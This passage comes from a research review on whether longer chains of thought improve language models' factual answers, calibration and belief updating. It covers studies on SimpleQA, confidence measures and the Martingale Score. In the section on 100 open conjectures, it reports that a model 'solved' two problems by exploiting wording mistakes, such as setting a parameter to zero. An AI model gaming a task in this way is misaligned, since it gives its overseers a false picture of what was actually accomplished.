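A dozen moves cannot prove what a hidden rule is, so even a perfect reasoner could guess wrong. But checking whether a proposed rule agrees with the recorded moves requires only logic. In 10% to 29% of the failures, the model generalised from a few examples without checking the rule properly, an error it could in principle have caught by thinking more.

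### Factual questions without a search tool

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions that the models had to answer from memory, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. They raised the effort setting, increased the token budget, or appended "Wait" as in the s1 experiments. Accuracy did not rise consistently for most models. o4-mini wrote over eight times as many tokens at high effort as at low, with almost no change in accuracy. Google's two Gemini 2.5 models did improve, mainly because the smallest budgets cut their reasoning short.

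Most of the models were told to answer only when sure, but longer reasoning made several of them answer more often. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave wrong answers to 25% more of the questions at high effort than at low. About 95% of its new errors came on questions it had declined at low effort. In one chain of thought, it first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then became fairly sure after inventing supporting details. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with more thinking, but in 93% of the cases where it avoided an error, it did so by declining to answer.

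Zhao and colleagues also compared short reasoning with little or none. These are their results on SimpleQA:

| Model | Thinking | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 20.1% | 24.5% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5 | Low effort | 41.4% | 14.9% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 12.6% | 29.1% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 256-token budget | 22.4% | 48.1% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 19.1% |
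| Qwen3-8B | On | 3.3% | 30.0% | 66.7% |

A little thinking doubled GPT-5's accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash also got more answers right, but mostly because it attempted more questions. The share of its attempts that were right rose only from 30% to 32%. Qwen3-8B gave no more right answers, but it gave less than half as many wrong ones because it abstained more often. Accuracy alone doesn't measure this improvement in deciding when to answer.

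### Why thinking cannot add a missing fact

Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the limited gains. Let c be the question, A its right answer, M the trained model, T everything the model writes, and R its final answer. Without a search tool, information about the right answer can reach the final answer only through training:

A → M → T → R.

Write I(A; M | c) for the information that the model holds about the answer, given the question. It is the number of bits by which knowing the model would reduce one's uncertainty about A. By a standard result called the data-processing inequality,

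I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; M | c).

In words, processing what a fixed model contains cannot add information about the answer. A second result, Fano's inequality, turns this into a limit on accuracy. If the question has m equally likely answers, then

P(R is wrong) ≥ 1 − (I(A; M | c) + 1) / log₂ m.

Suppose someone asks a model for a stranger's birthday, and its training text contained nothing about it. There are 365 possible answers, log₂ 365 is about 8.5, and the model has zero bits of information about the answer, so by the formula it must be wrong at least 88% of the time. (The limit is loose, since guessing is wrong 99.7% of the time.) The formula doesn't include the length of the chain of thought, so the limit is the same after a million tokens as after ten. A model that attempts more such questions will mostly add wrong answers.

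A logical inductor can't work out the name of an award winner either, because the name doesn't follow from the axioms of arithmetic. So a model's failure to produce such a name after long thought is consistent with logical induction.

### Why the argument does not cover logical questions

Now suppose the question is whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. The question determines the answer, so A has no uncertainty given c, and every term in the data-processing inequality is zero. The inequality still holds, but it places no limit on accuracy. Fano's inequality doesn't apply either, because it assumes several equally likely answers.

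A pocket calculator can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, even though its maker stored nothing about their product. Information theory treats whatever follows from the question as already known, just as the laws of probability require logical omniscience. It can set a limit on what a reasoner knows about the world, but it doesn't measure the work needed to derive a consequence.

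Zhao and colleagues similarly distinguish problems limited by information from problems limited by computation. They tested GPT-5 mini on hard research questions with and without a search tool. With search, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without search, accuracy did not change even with nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and wrong answers rose by over 10 percentage points. The gain with search doesn't come from thinking alone, though, because search brings in new observations. Their test on FRAMES illustrates the distinction better. Its questions combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. Without search, going from minimal thinking to low effort raised GPT-5's accuracy on FRAMES from 14.6% to 64.9%.

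### Facts that a model stores but cannot reach at once

Recalling a fact can itself take computation. A model's weights don't change while it thinks, and the weights and the text already determine whether the model would produce a certain name after the right preparation.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it in its original context, and as known if the model could answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. A model might, for example, say where Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they could not recall 25% to 33% of them. Across the models tested, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored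 but not known without it.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that even meaningless text helps. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the length of the original reasoning. Accuracy on a checked version of SimpleQA was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% when reasoning was off. Repeating the phrase also worked better than writing it once, so the gain did not come only from being in thinking mode. Filler lets a transformer do more computation in parallel but does not add sequential steps, and the parallel computation may be enough to find a stored fact. The benefit peaked at about 2,048 tokens and then declined.

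Real reasoning helped more than filler, largely because it brought up related facts, but chains that contained invented facts were more likely to end in wrong answers. Models may not yet be using this kind of reasoning well. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised gpt-oss-20b's scores on two sets of factual questions by just over one point, but did not improve its scores in mathematics. A model whose accuracy on factual questions stays flat with more thinking may therefore have the facts but search its memory poorly.

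### Losing a right answer along the way

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, tested whether two open language models, Qwen3 and InternS1, lose right answers as they reason. They cut the models' chains of thought at many points and forced an answer at each. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, 20% to 22% of the chains gave the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one. On problems from the 2025 AIME, the figure was 33% for both models.

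Some of these early right answers were probably luck. On a question with four options, a model guessing at random at just four cuts would hit the right answer at least once 68% of the time, and Qwen3's chains on GPQA averaged 125 steps. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so luck explains less there. In the main experiments, which used models that read images as well as text, calculation mistakes were rarely the reason a model lost the right answer. One model correctly answered that krill would decline if gulls disappeared, then switched to herring, although its own explanation had herring increasing.

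Guan, Li and colleagues (*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, 2026) cut each chain of reasoning about every 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers at each cut to reduce the role of luck. Across six open models, accuracy at the end of a chain was on average 9 percentage points below its highest level along the same chain. The drop was under 2 points on MATH-500 but 17 points on GPQA.

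Picking the highest of many noisy measurements still exaggerates the drop. If a model's true accuracy on a question stays at 50%, and 16 answers are sampled at each of 20 cuts, the best cut will show about 73% on average, so accuracy will appear to drop 23 points by chance alone. The error is smaller where the 16 answers mostly agree. Guan and colleagues also measured how accuracy changed from step to step, which doesn't require choosing a best point. Most steps late in a chain left accuracy unchanged, but among the rest, falls became more common relative to rises, and in some stretches falls outnumbered rises.

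### Newer models

The 2026 tests of newer models use different tasks, so it is not known whether these models would still get worse with more thinking on the counting, grading and zebra tasks. In the 2026 tests, large gains from more thinking are common. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved puzzles about who is in front of whom, and its accuracy was 20.6 points higher with low reasoning effort than with no reasoning. At higher settings, it was nearly perfect on all but the longest puzzles. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), the scientific judgement of the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with effort, while that of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not.

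Where newer models fail to gain, their accuracy usually stays flat:

- *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) compares models on mazes. GPT-5.5 solved 15 without reasoning and 96 at medium effort. The Claude models solved between 2 and 6 at every setting, and Claude Sonnet fell from 6 to 2 when its low-effort reasoning was on.
- In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5's accuracy on difficult visual tasks rose only from 2.4% to 10.6% while the cost grew almost a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 gained nothing from 31 times the spending. The answers were in the images, but the models failed to extract the details they needed.
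- In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), a test of expressions whose meaning depends on context, GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.156 to 0.942 with effort. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each declined at one step up. For Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, the best and worst settings differed by less than 0.025, so those dips were small.

### Declines that logical induction permits

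Logical induction permits any behaviour over a finite time, so no single decline in accuracy can contradict it. Sound reasoning can also lead from a right answer to a wrong one. Suppose a reasoner gives a 50% probability that a digit is even, finds a clue that raises this to 70%, and then finds another that lowers it to 40%. If the digit is even, the reasoner has abandoned the right answer without making a mistake. An observer who knows the answer can always identify when the reasoner should have stopped.

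However, a good reasoner would not expect its later answers to be worse on average than its earlier ones, and the cut-off experiments don't show such a decline overall. In Caldarella and colleagues' tests, Qwen3's accuracy on GPQA was 37.0% with no chain and 55.8% with a full one. For the image-reading models, they also tried stopping the chain once the answer had stayed the same for five steps, a rule that needs no answer key. This lowered average accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%.

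The counting questions are a more serious problem for the comparison. Opus 4's average accuracy on them fell as its assigned budget grew, even though anyone could identify such questions in advance and answer them with almost no work. A logical inductor could price the right answers at 85 cents for only a limited time, because otherwise a trader would exploit it. A language model with fixed weights has no such pressure to improve, and if it answers each question separately, it is as likely to be distracted on the 2,500th as on the first.

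## Does more thinking improve calibration?

Longer reasoning can help a model judge which of its answers are right, even if it doesn't make them more accurate. The main evidence comes from open models whose stated confidence became more accurate as their chains of thought went on. But in other experiments, including some with newer models, confidence sometimes rose faster than accuracy.

### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

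*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain short factual questions, and the other four contain harder multiple-choice questions, half of them mathematical. The models were prompted to work out an answer, assess how sure they were, and choose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%).

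Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. They report that the reasoning model did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The count should be 32, because their full results contain one more exception, in which the reasoning model had a worse expected calibration error (ECE) than its counterpart (0.105 versus 0.094). The reasoning model had the better Brier score in all 36.

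The factual questions are the most informative, because reasoning hardly changes how many of them a model gets right. These are the results for GLM-Z1, a reasoning model, and its counterpart GLM-4:

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | GLM-4 | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.137 | 0.675 |
| TriviaQA | GLM-Z1 | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.120 | 0.777 |
| NonambigQA | GLM-4 | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.269 | 0.643 |
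| NonambigQA | GLM-Z1 | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.251 | 0.721 |

On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 answered correctly seven percentage points less often, but its confidence was still more accurate on all three measures, so better answers cannot explain that improvement.

Reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in their training as well as in how long they think, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of thinking. Qwen3-32B avoids this problem because users can switch its thinking on and off. However, its main results with thinking on match those of another model, QwQ, to three decimal places on all six datasets, so one row is probably a copying error. In a separate test, where models gave their confidence in words rather than numbers, Qwen3 judged its TriviaQA answers better with thinking on. Its Brier score fell from 0.213 to 0.147 and its ECE from 0.169 to 0.079.

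The reasoning models' advantage depends partly on how they are asked for their confidence. Calibration generally got worse for both reasoning and non-reasoning models when they wrote a probability directly instead of choosing a confidence level. On NonambigQA, three of the four reasoning models tested this way had a higher ECE than their non-reasoning counterparts. Two of those gaps were tiny, but GLM-Z1's ECE was 0.306, compared with 0.217 for GLM-4.

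### How confidence changes along the chain

Yoon and colleagues also cut each chain of thought at 10% steps, from 0% to 100% of its tokens, and made the model give its answer and confidence at each cut. They used only the two factual sets, where accuracy stays fairly stable, so most of the change in the Brier score comes from the confidence. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, the Brier score on NonambigQA fell from 0.365 with no chain to 0.241 with the whole chain, and on TriviaQA from 0.206 to 0.157.

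The other reasoning models also improved steadily along the chain of thought on nearly every measure, but ordinary models did not improve consistently. On NonambigQA, the ordinary models' Brier scores were lowest before they had written anything.

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. It gave the right answer, Cleisthenes, at every point where its reasoning was cut off. Its confidence rose when the reasoning included a supporting detail, fell when Pericles came up as an alternative, and rose again when he was ruled out. Because the answer stayed the same, the effect of the reasoning is visible only in the confidence.

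This experiment comes close to testing whether calibration rises with more thinking, as logical induction suggests, because the model and the questions stay the same while the amount of thinking grows. But the questions are factual, so the model mostly recalls facts and compares candidate answers, and does little deriving of consequences. The chains also end where the model stopped on its own. When the researchers forced the models to continue by appending "Wait", as in the s1 experiments, calibration did not reliably improve. The results support letting a reasoning model finish its chain, but they don't show that a longer chain would be better.

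### What doubts and alternatives contribute

To find out which part of the chain helps, Yoon and colleagues edited the chains of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and asked it for its answer and confidence again. In one version they removed the passage in which the model assesses its own confidence. In another, GPT-4.1 removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". In a third, it removed every alternative and every change of direction, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer. These are the results on NonambigQA:

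| Chain of thought | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.241 | 0.749 |
| No assessment of confidence | 49.4% | 0.187 | 0.247 | 0.718 |
| No expressions of doubt | 50.0% | 0.262 | 0.263 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 50.0% | 0.341 | 0.320 | 0.728 |
| No chain | 45.7% | 0.359 | 0.365 | 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives did not reduce accuracy, but it undid nearly two thirds of the chain's improvement in the Brier score. On TriviaQA, the edited chain gave an ECE of 0.161, slightly worse than the 0.150 with no chain. The passage about confidence made little difference.

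Without expressions of doubt, the model became overconfident but separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. On TriviaQA it gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the 95% answers were usually right. The doubts evidently lowered confidence overall without improving the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports a related pattern in 15 models. Training models to think made them acknowledge uncertainty more often, but these acknowledgements often failed to predict whether the answer was right, and were sometimes more common when it was.

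One weakness of the editing experiment is that deleting the alternatives also deletes the evidence against the answer. A person who saw only the evidence for an answer would be overconfident too. The experiment shows that the model's confidence depends on reading both sides of the argument, but not that the model had to write the argument itself.

The effect does not require special training. Yoon and colleagues showed ordinary models three examples of a reasoning model's chains of thought and asked the models to reason the same way. GLM-4's Brier score on NonambigQA fell from 0.347 to 0.218, while its accuracy rose by less than three points.

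### When a larger budget raised overconfidence

The conclusion of *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) seems to contradict these results. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) labels many of the findings in its reports with "low", "medium", "high" or "very high confidence". Lacombe and colleagues removed the labels from 300 of these statements and asked models to guess them.

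They then ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking budgets from zero to 24,576 tokens. Without thinking, it guessed 41.7% of the labels correctly. Accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. To measure overconfidence, they scored the labels from 0 for "low" to 3 for "very high" and compared the model's average with the experts'. The model's average was 6% too high with no thinking and 21.3% too high with a budget of 384 tokens.

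A second test used the International Agency for Research on Cancer's official classifications of how strong the evidence is that various substances and exposures cause cancer. Introducing reasoning lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 62.4%, and the largest budget did not restore it. Overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens.

In both tests, the reported rise in overconfidence happened within the first few hundred tokens, about a page of text. Such a small budget may stop the model mid-reasoning, as Zhao and colleagues found with Gemini models on factual questions. These figures are therefore better evidence about short, interrupted thinking than about long thinking.

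Letting the models search the web had a far larger effect on their accuracy on the climate statements, raising it from 48.7% to 89.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 45.0% to 88.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that the models lacked evidence rather than reasoning ability. A simpler explanation is that the models may have found the original sentences and copied the answers, since the IPCC prints each label in brackets at the end of the sentence. The researchers report no check for this.

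### Confidence in an answer and guesses about experts

Yoon and colleagues measured how sure a model was that its own answer was right, whereas Lacombe and colleagues asked the model to guess how sure a panel of experts was about a statement. Lacombe and colleagues counted the model as overconfident if its guesses were too high.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Suppose the experts labelled 60% of the statements "medium" and 40% "high". One model labels every statement "high" and gives each label a 40% chance of being right. It overstates the experts' confidence but is perfectly calibrated about its own answers. Another model gets only 45% of the labels right, with as many too high as too low, and gives each label a 99% chance of being right. The climate test would show no overconfidence, although this model is badly overconfident about its own answers.

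The experts' labels are also empirical facts, so logical induction says nothing about whether thinking should improve a model's guesses at them.

The results are therefore compatible. Lacombe and colleagues set the thinking budget themselves, so their experiment is the better test of the effect of more thinking, but they did not measure the model's confidence in its own answers. Yoon and colleagues measured that confidence and found no reliable benefit in the one test where they forced the models to keep thinking past the point where the models stopped on their own.

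### Training changes when confidence is informative

Whether confidence improves along the chain may depend on how developers trained the model. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same mixture of mathematics problems:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate a stronger model's chains of thought that had ended in the right answer.
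- In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own chains and received a reward only if the final answer was right.
- In on-policy distillation, it wrote its own chains and the stronger model supplied a target for every token.

The researchers measured how concentrated each model's probabilities were on a few of the likely tokens at each position, rather than asking the model how sure it was. Averaging this over a chain gives a confidence score that can rank answers. The score isn't the probability that an answer is right, so it doesn't measure calibration in the strict sense.

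Before any reasoning, the reinforcement-learning model tended to be more confident on the problems it would fail than on those it would solve. Its confidence predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.320 across four sets of problems, where 0.5 is chance. The distilled model scored 0.644, the imitating model 0.526, and the original model 0.594.

At the start of the chain of thought, the reinforcement-learning model was nearly as confident in its wrong attempts as in its right ones, and the two confidence levels diverged once it had committed to an approach. The distilled model's confidence distinguished right attempts from wrong ones early on, but later the model became more confident in its wrong attempts than in its right ones.

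These differences affected a vote among many attempts. Keeping only the most confident tenth of the attempts raised the reinforcement-learning model's average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the imitating model's from 59.8% to 54.4% and the distilled model's from 58.5% to 53.5%.

The figures before and after the chain of thought measure different things, since the early score ranks problems and the later one ranks attempts at the same problem. The models are also small, and two of the four sets contain only 30 problems each. Still, the distilled model is a clear example of confidence becoming less informative with more thinking, whereas one would expect the opposite from a logical inductor.

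A model can also become confident too early in its reasoning. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) stopped a small reasoning model on hard mathematics problems when its confidence at a single step was high enough. The model got 44% of the problems right, compared with 55% when it finished its reasoning.

### Results on newer models

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Before solving a problem, each model estimated its chance of solving it correctly. After reasoning and answering, it estimated the probability that its answer was right. Both estimates concern the same answer, so their Brier scores are directly comparable.

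| Model | Questions | Brier score before solving | Brier score after solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.209 | 0.203 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.366 | 0.330 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic puzzles | 0.469 | 0.313 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.231 | 0.140 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic puzzles | 0.316 | 0.456 |

Solving the problem improved the estimate in five of the six cases. The 95% intervals before and after are clearly separate only for the logic puzzles, where the uncertainty is purely logical. On these puzzles, thinking made Claude Sonnet 4.6 much worse at judging its own answers and the other model much better. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE also rose, from 0.341 to 0.472.

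GPT-5.4's scores after solving the mathematics problems and puzzles were both worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving a probability of 50%. The marking may explain some of this, since automatic matching can reject a right answer written in an unexpected form.

*ThinkJev* (2026) measured models' confidence at several thinking budgets. Raw confidence rose faster than accuracy, so the models became more overconfident the longer they thought. The researchers corrected for this by rescaling the confidence separately at each budget, but the ECE of Qwen3.8-27B was still higher with its full chain (0.058) than with no thinking (0.029). Both errors are small, but thinking doubled the error while improving the answers.

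Other results vary from model to model:

- In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), models estimated real-world quantities and gave ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. The best combination of model and effort setting managed 44%. Across all the thinking models, more effort brought no significant improvement.
- *TRAPSBench* (2026) includes questions about videos that the videos cannot answer. Thinking made Gemini 2.5 Flash decline more of these questions, while Qwen3-VL declined fewer. Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a smaller reasoning budget made almost no difference.

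High confidence in wrong answers was still common in 2026, whatever the effect of thinking. In *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* (2026), GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each averaged over 91% confidence in their wrong answers. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists February 2026 results on the very difficult exam of that name. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 45.9% correctly with a calibration error of 50%, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34.4% correctly with an error of 46%. Scale AI, which publishes the ranking, squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more than they do in the ECE.

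### Forecasts for 100 open conjectures

All these tests used questions with known answers, but Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) used unsolved problems in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* On 12 August 2026, they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved shapes using differential equations. They asked it to choose problems it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and to estimate its chance of success on each. It then worked on them until 1 September, with access to the web and mathematical software. The researchers checked its solutions in the proof checker Lean, although some of the proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library does not yet include.

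Eight of the 100 problems had already been solved, two of them by the model while it was preparing the list. Three more did not state a clear claim that could be true or false. The model answered two others by exploiting mistakes in the researchers' wording. In one, it set a parameter to zero, which made the equation hold automatically. Excluding these 13 problems, the model solved 9 of the remaining 87.

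| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the actual rate was 10.3%. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. A forecaster who knew the overall rate in advance and forecast 10.3% every time would have scored 0.093.

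Solved problems tended to have higher forecasts than unsolved ones (AUROC 0.714), but this ranking adds little accuracy by itself. If we subtract the average error of about 51 percentage points from every forecast, the Brier score falls to about 0.088, barely better than the 0.093 from forecasting 10.3% for every problem.

Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often treated a reduction as if it were a proof. For example, it estimated an 85% chance that it would settle one conjecture about minimal surfaces. It showed that the conjecture would follow from two conditions on the signs of certain numbers, which it could not prove. A reduction can seem like most of a proof even when the simpler-looking problem is as hard as the original.

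The study's most important limitation is that the model chose the problems. Suppose a model considers 1,000 problems and has a 10% chance of solving each. It estimates its chance at 5% for 900 of them and at 55% for the other 100, so its average estimate is right. But if the experiment includes only the problems it rated above 50%, its average estimate is 55%, while its chance of solving each is still 10%. Choosing problems this way selects the ones on which the model was too optimistic.

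This means that the 51-point gap may not apply to problems that somebody else chooses. The forecasts are still miscalibrated, because a calibrated forecaster's 55% claims come true about 55% of the time, even if we look only at those claims. The instructions may also have widened the gap, because a model that must name 100 problems with at least a 50% chance of success has no way to report that it can find only 20.

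There are other reasons for caution:

- The nine solutions are not independent. One argument settled two linked problems and another settled three, so there were only about six separate successes. When the researchers allowed for such links, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes chance.
- Nobody fixed the budget for each problem in advance, and the study doesn't report how much work went into each one. If the model worked harder on the problems it rated highly, its ranking would look better than it was.
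- The model made its forecasts only once, before trying to solve the problems. The study therefore measures how well calibrated it was at the start, but not whether thinking improved its calibration.

### Whether a conjecture is true and whether the model will settle it

The forecasts in this study were about the model's own success, which is different from whether the conjectures are true. A mathematician may be 95% sure that a famous conjecture is true and 99% sure of not being able to prove it. The two probabilities are related as follows:

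P(settles it) = P(true) × P(proves it, if true) + P(false) × P(refutes it, if false).

Suppose a model thinks a conjecture is 90% likely to be true. It expects to find a proof 5% of the time if the conjecture is true, and a counterexample 40% of the time if it is false. Its estimated chance of settling the conjecture is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 8.5%. A model that thinks another conjecture is 50% likely to be true could arrive at the same 8.5%. So we can't infer how likely a model thinks a conjecture is to be true from its estimated chance of settling it.

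Logical induction's calibration theorems concern the probabilities of sentences that the axioms settle. Here, that means the probability that the conjecture is true. The theorems could also cover the sentence "The model will settle this conjecture" if it described a fixed program running for a fixed number of steps. But the model in this study searched the web and had no fixed budget, and people judged its answers afterwards. Its poor forecasts show that it overestimated its own abilities, but not whether its beliefs about geometric analysis were well calibrated.

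### What a direct test would record

A direct test would need conjectures that the model did not choose. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested three GPT models in turn on 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent mathematics papers, giving each later model only those still unsolved. The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, and 84% of these passed a check by another copy of the model. But no expert checked them, and some of the counterexamples were trivial cases that the mathematicians who posed the conjectures had probably meant to exclude.

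Formal statements avoid much of this ambiguity. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) uses 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, all written in Lean. A model settles a conjecture by proving it or its negation, and a program checks the proof. The models had no network access, so they got no new information about the outside world. With a budget of $50 per conjecture, the best model settled 147 (30%). *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses the same rule for 68 conjectures that had no known proof in August 2026.

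Such a set-up would become a test of belief if the experimenter also asked for probabilities along the way. Before the model starts, and again each time it has spent a set amount, it would state how likely the conjecture is to be true and how likely it is to settle the conjecture within the full budget. For one conjecture, the record might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Spent so far | Probability that it is true | Probability of settling it by $200 | Status |
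|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 70% | 30% | Open |
| $10 | 80% | 25% | Open |
| $50 | 92% | 35% | Open |
| $140 | | | Proved |

In this example, the model's squared error on the conjecture falls from 0.09 to 0.04 and then to 0.0064, all before it has a proof. If the average error over many conjectures fell this way, that would be the kind of improvement logical induction describes. Probabilities stated after the proof would add no evidence of this improvement, because by then the model only has to read its own result.

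Adamczewski's figures suggest there would be enough cases. He expects the best models he tested to settle about 216 of the 492 conjectures with $200 each. That is 69 more than the 147 settled with $50, although some of the increase comes from using newer models. Conjectures that a model settles late are the useful ones because they leave time to record its beliefs at several stages.

The test would also have to follow up the unsettled conjectures, because false conjectures may be easier to settle than true ones. If a model worked on 1,000 conjectures like the one in the earlier example, each 90% likely to be true, it would prove about 45 of the 900 true ones and refute about 40 of the 100 false ones. Only 53% of the settled conjectures would be true, so the model would look badly overconfident even if it had correctly assigned each one a probability of 90%. Larger budgets, stronger models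 and human mathematicians could reduce this bias by settling more of the remaining conjectures later. The forecasts of success don't have this problem, because the experimenter can score all of them as soon as the budget runs out.

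## Do beliefs move predictably during a chain of thought?

If a reasoner can predict which way its belief will move, it should already have changed that belief. A logical inductor follows this rule more and more closely over time. In the main test on language models, the models' probabilities consistently violated it. As a chain of thought went on, high probabilities tended to rise and low ones to fall. This pattern can occur because the final probabilities are overconfident, or because the initial ones were too cautious and further reasoning corrected them.

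### From the rule to a regression

Suppose a model gives a claim probability b before reasoning and q afterwards, and let Δ = q − b be the change. If the model's expectations about its own later beliefs are right on average, the change averages zero among all claims that start at the same probability p:

E[Δ | b = p] = 0 for every p.

Few experiments include enough claims that start at exactly 70% to check each value of p separately. A researcher can instead fit a straight line to all the claims,

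Δ = β₀ + β₁b + error,

and look at the slope β₁, which equals Cov(Δ, b) / Var(b). The covariance in the numerator is E[Δ × b] − E[Δ] × E[b]. If the change averages zero at every starting probability, both terms are zero, so the slope is zero too. A positive slope means that claims which start high gain more, or lose less, than claims which start low.

A zero slope doesn't prove that the reasoning is good. A model that added random noise to its beliefs would have a slope of about zero, but its Brier score would get worse.

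### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) used this slope in *Martingale Score* to measure what they call belief entrenchment. If the score is +0.1, two claims that start at 80% and 20% end up six percentage points further apart on average.

The study tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models on three tasks: forecasting events from two prediction sites, judging opinions posted on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and deciding whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model worked under three conditions: no special instruction, an instruction to doubt its own opinion, and an instruction to argue only for that opinion. The rule against predictable changes still applies, even though these are not questions of pure logic, because no new evidence arrived during the chains of thought.

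The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations, and 48 of the positive scores were statistically significant.

| Questions | Average score per reasoning step | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | +0.037 | +0.002, +0.090 |
| Opinions | +0.10 | +0.050, +0.146 |
| Paper decisions | +0.057 | −0.149, +0.103 |

All three negative scores came from paper decisions under the instruction to argue only for the existing opinion, which should have produced the most entrenchment. The study's reported average for paper decisions, 0.086, matches the average of the scores with their minus signs ignored.

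The scores look small because each covers a single step of reasoning. If a slope of 0.037 held for ten steps in a row, it would multiply the gap between two beliefs by about 1.44 (1.037¹⁰). A slope of 0.10 would multiply the gap by about 2.6.

When each model debated a copy of itself instead, 12 of the 18 scores on forecasts were negative and none was significant. All 18 scores on paper decisions were positive and averaged 0.14.

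DeepSeek R1 is the only one of the six models trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. It was significantly less entrenched than the others, and its beliefs moved towards the truth more often. He, Shirado and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study such models systematically. Their results therefore mostly describe models prompted to reason step by step, and may not apply to the reasoning models of 2026.

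### What measurement error can and cannot explain

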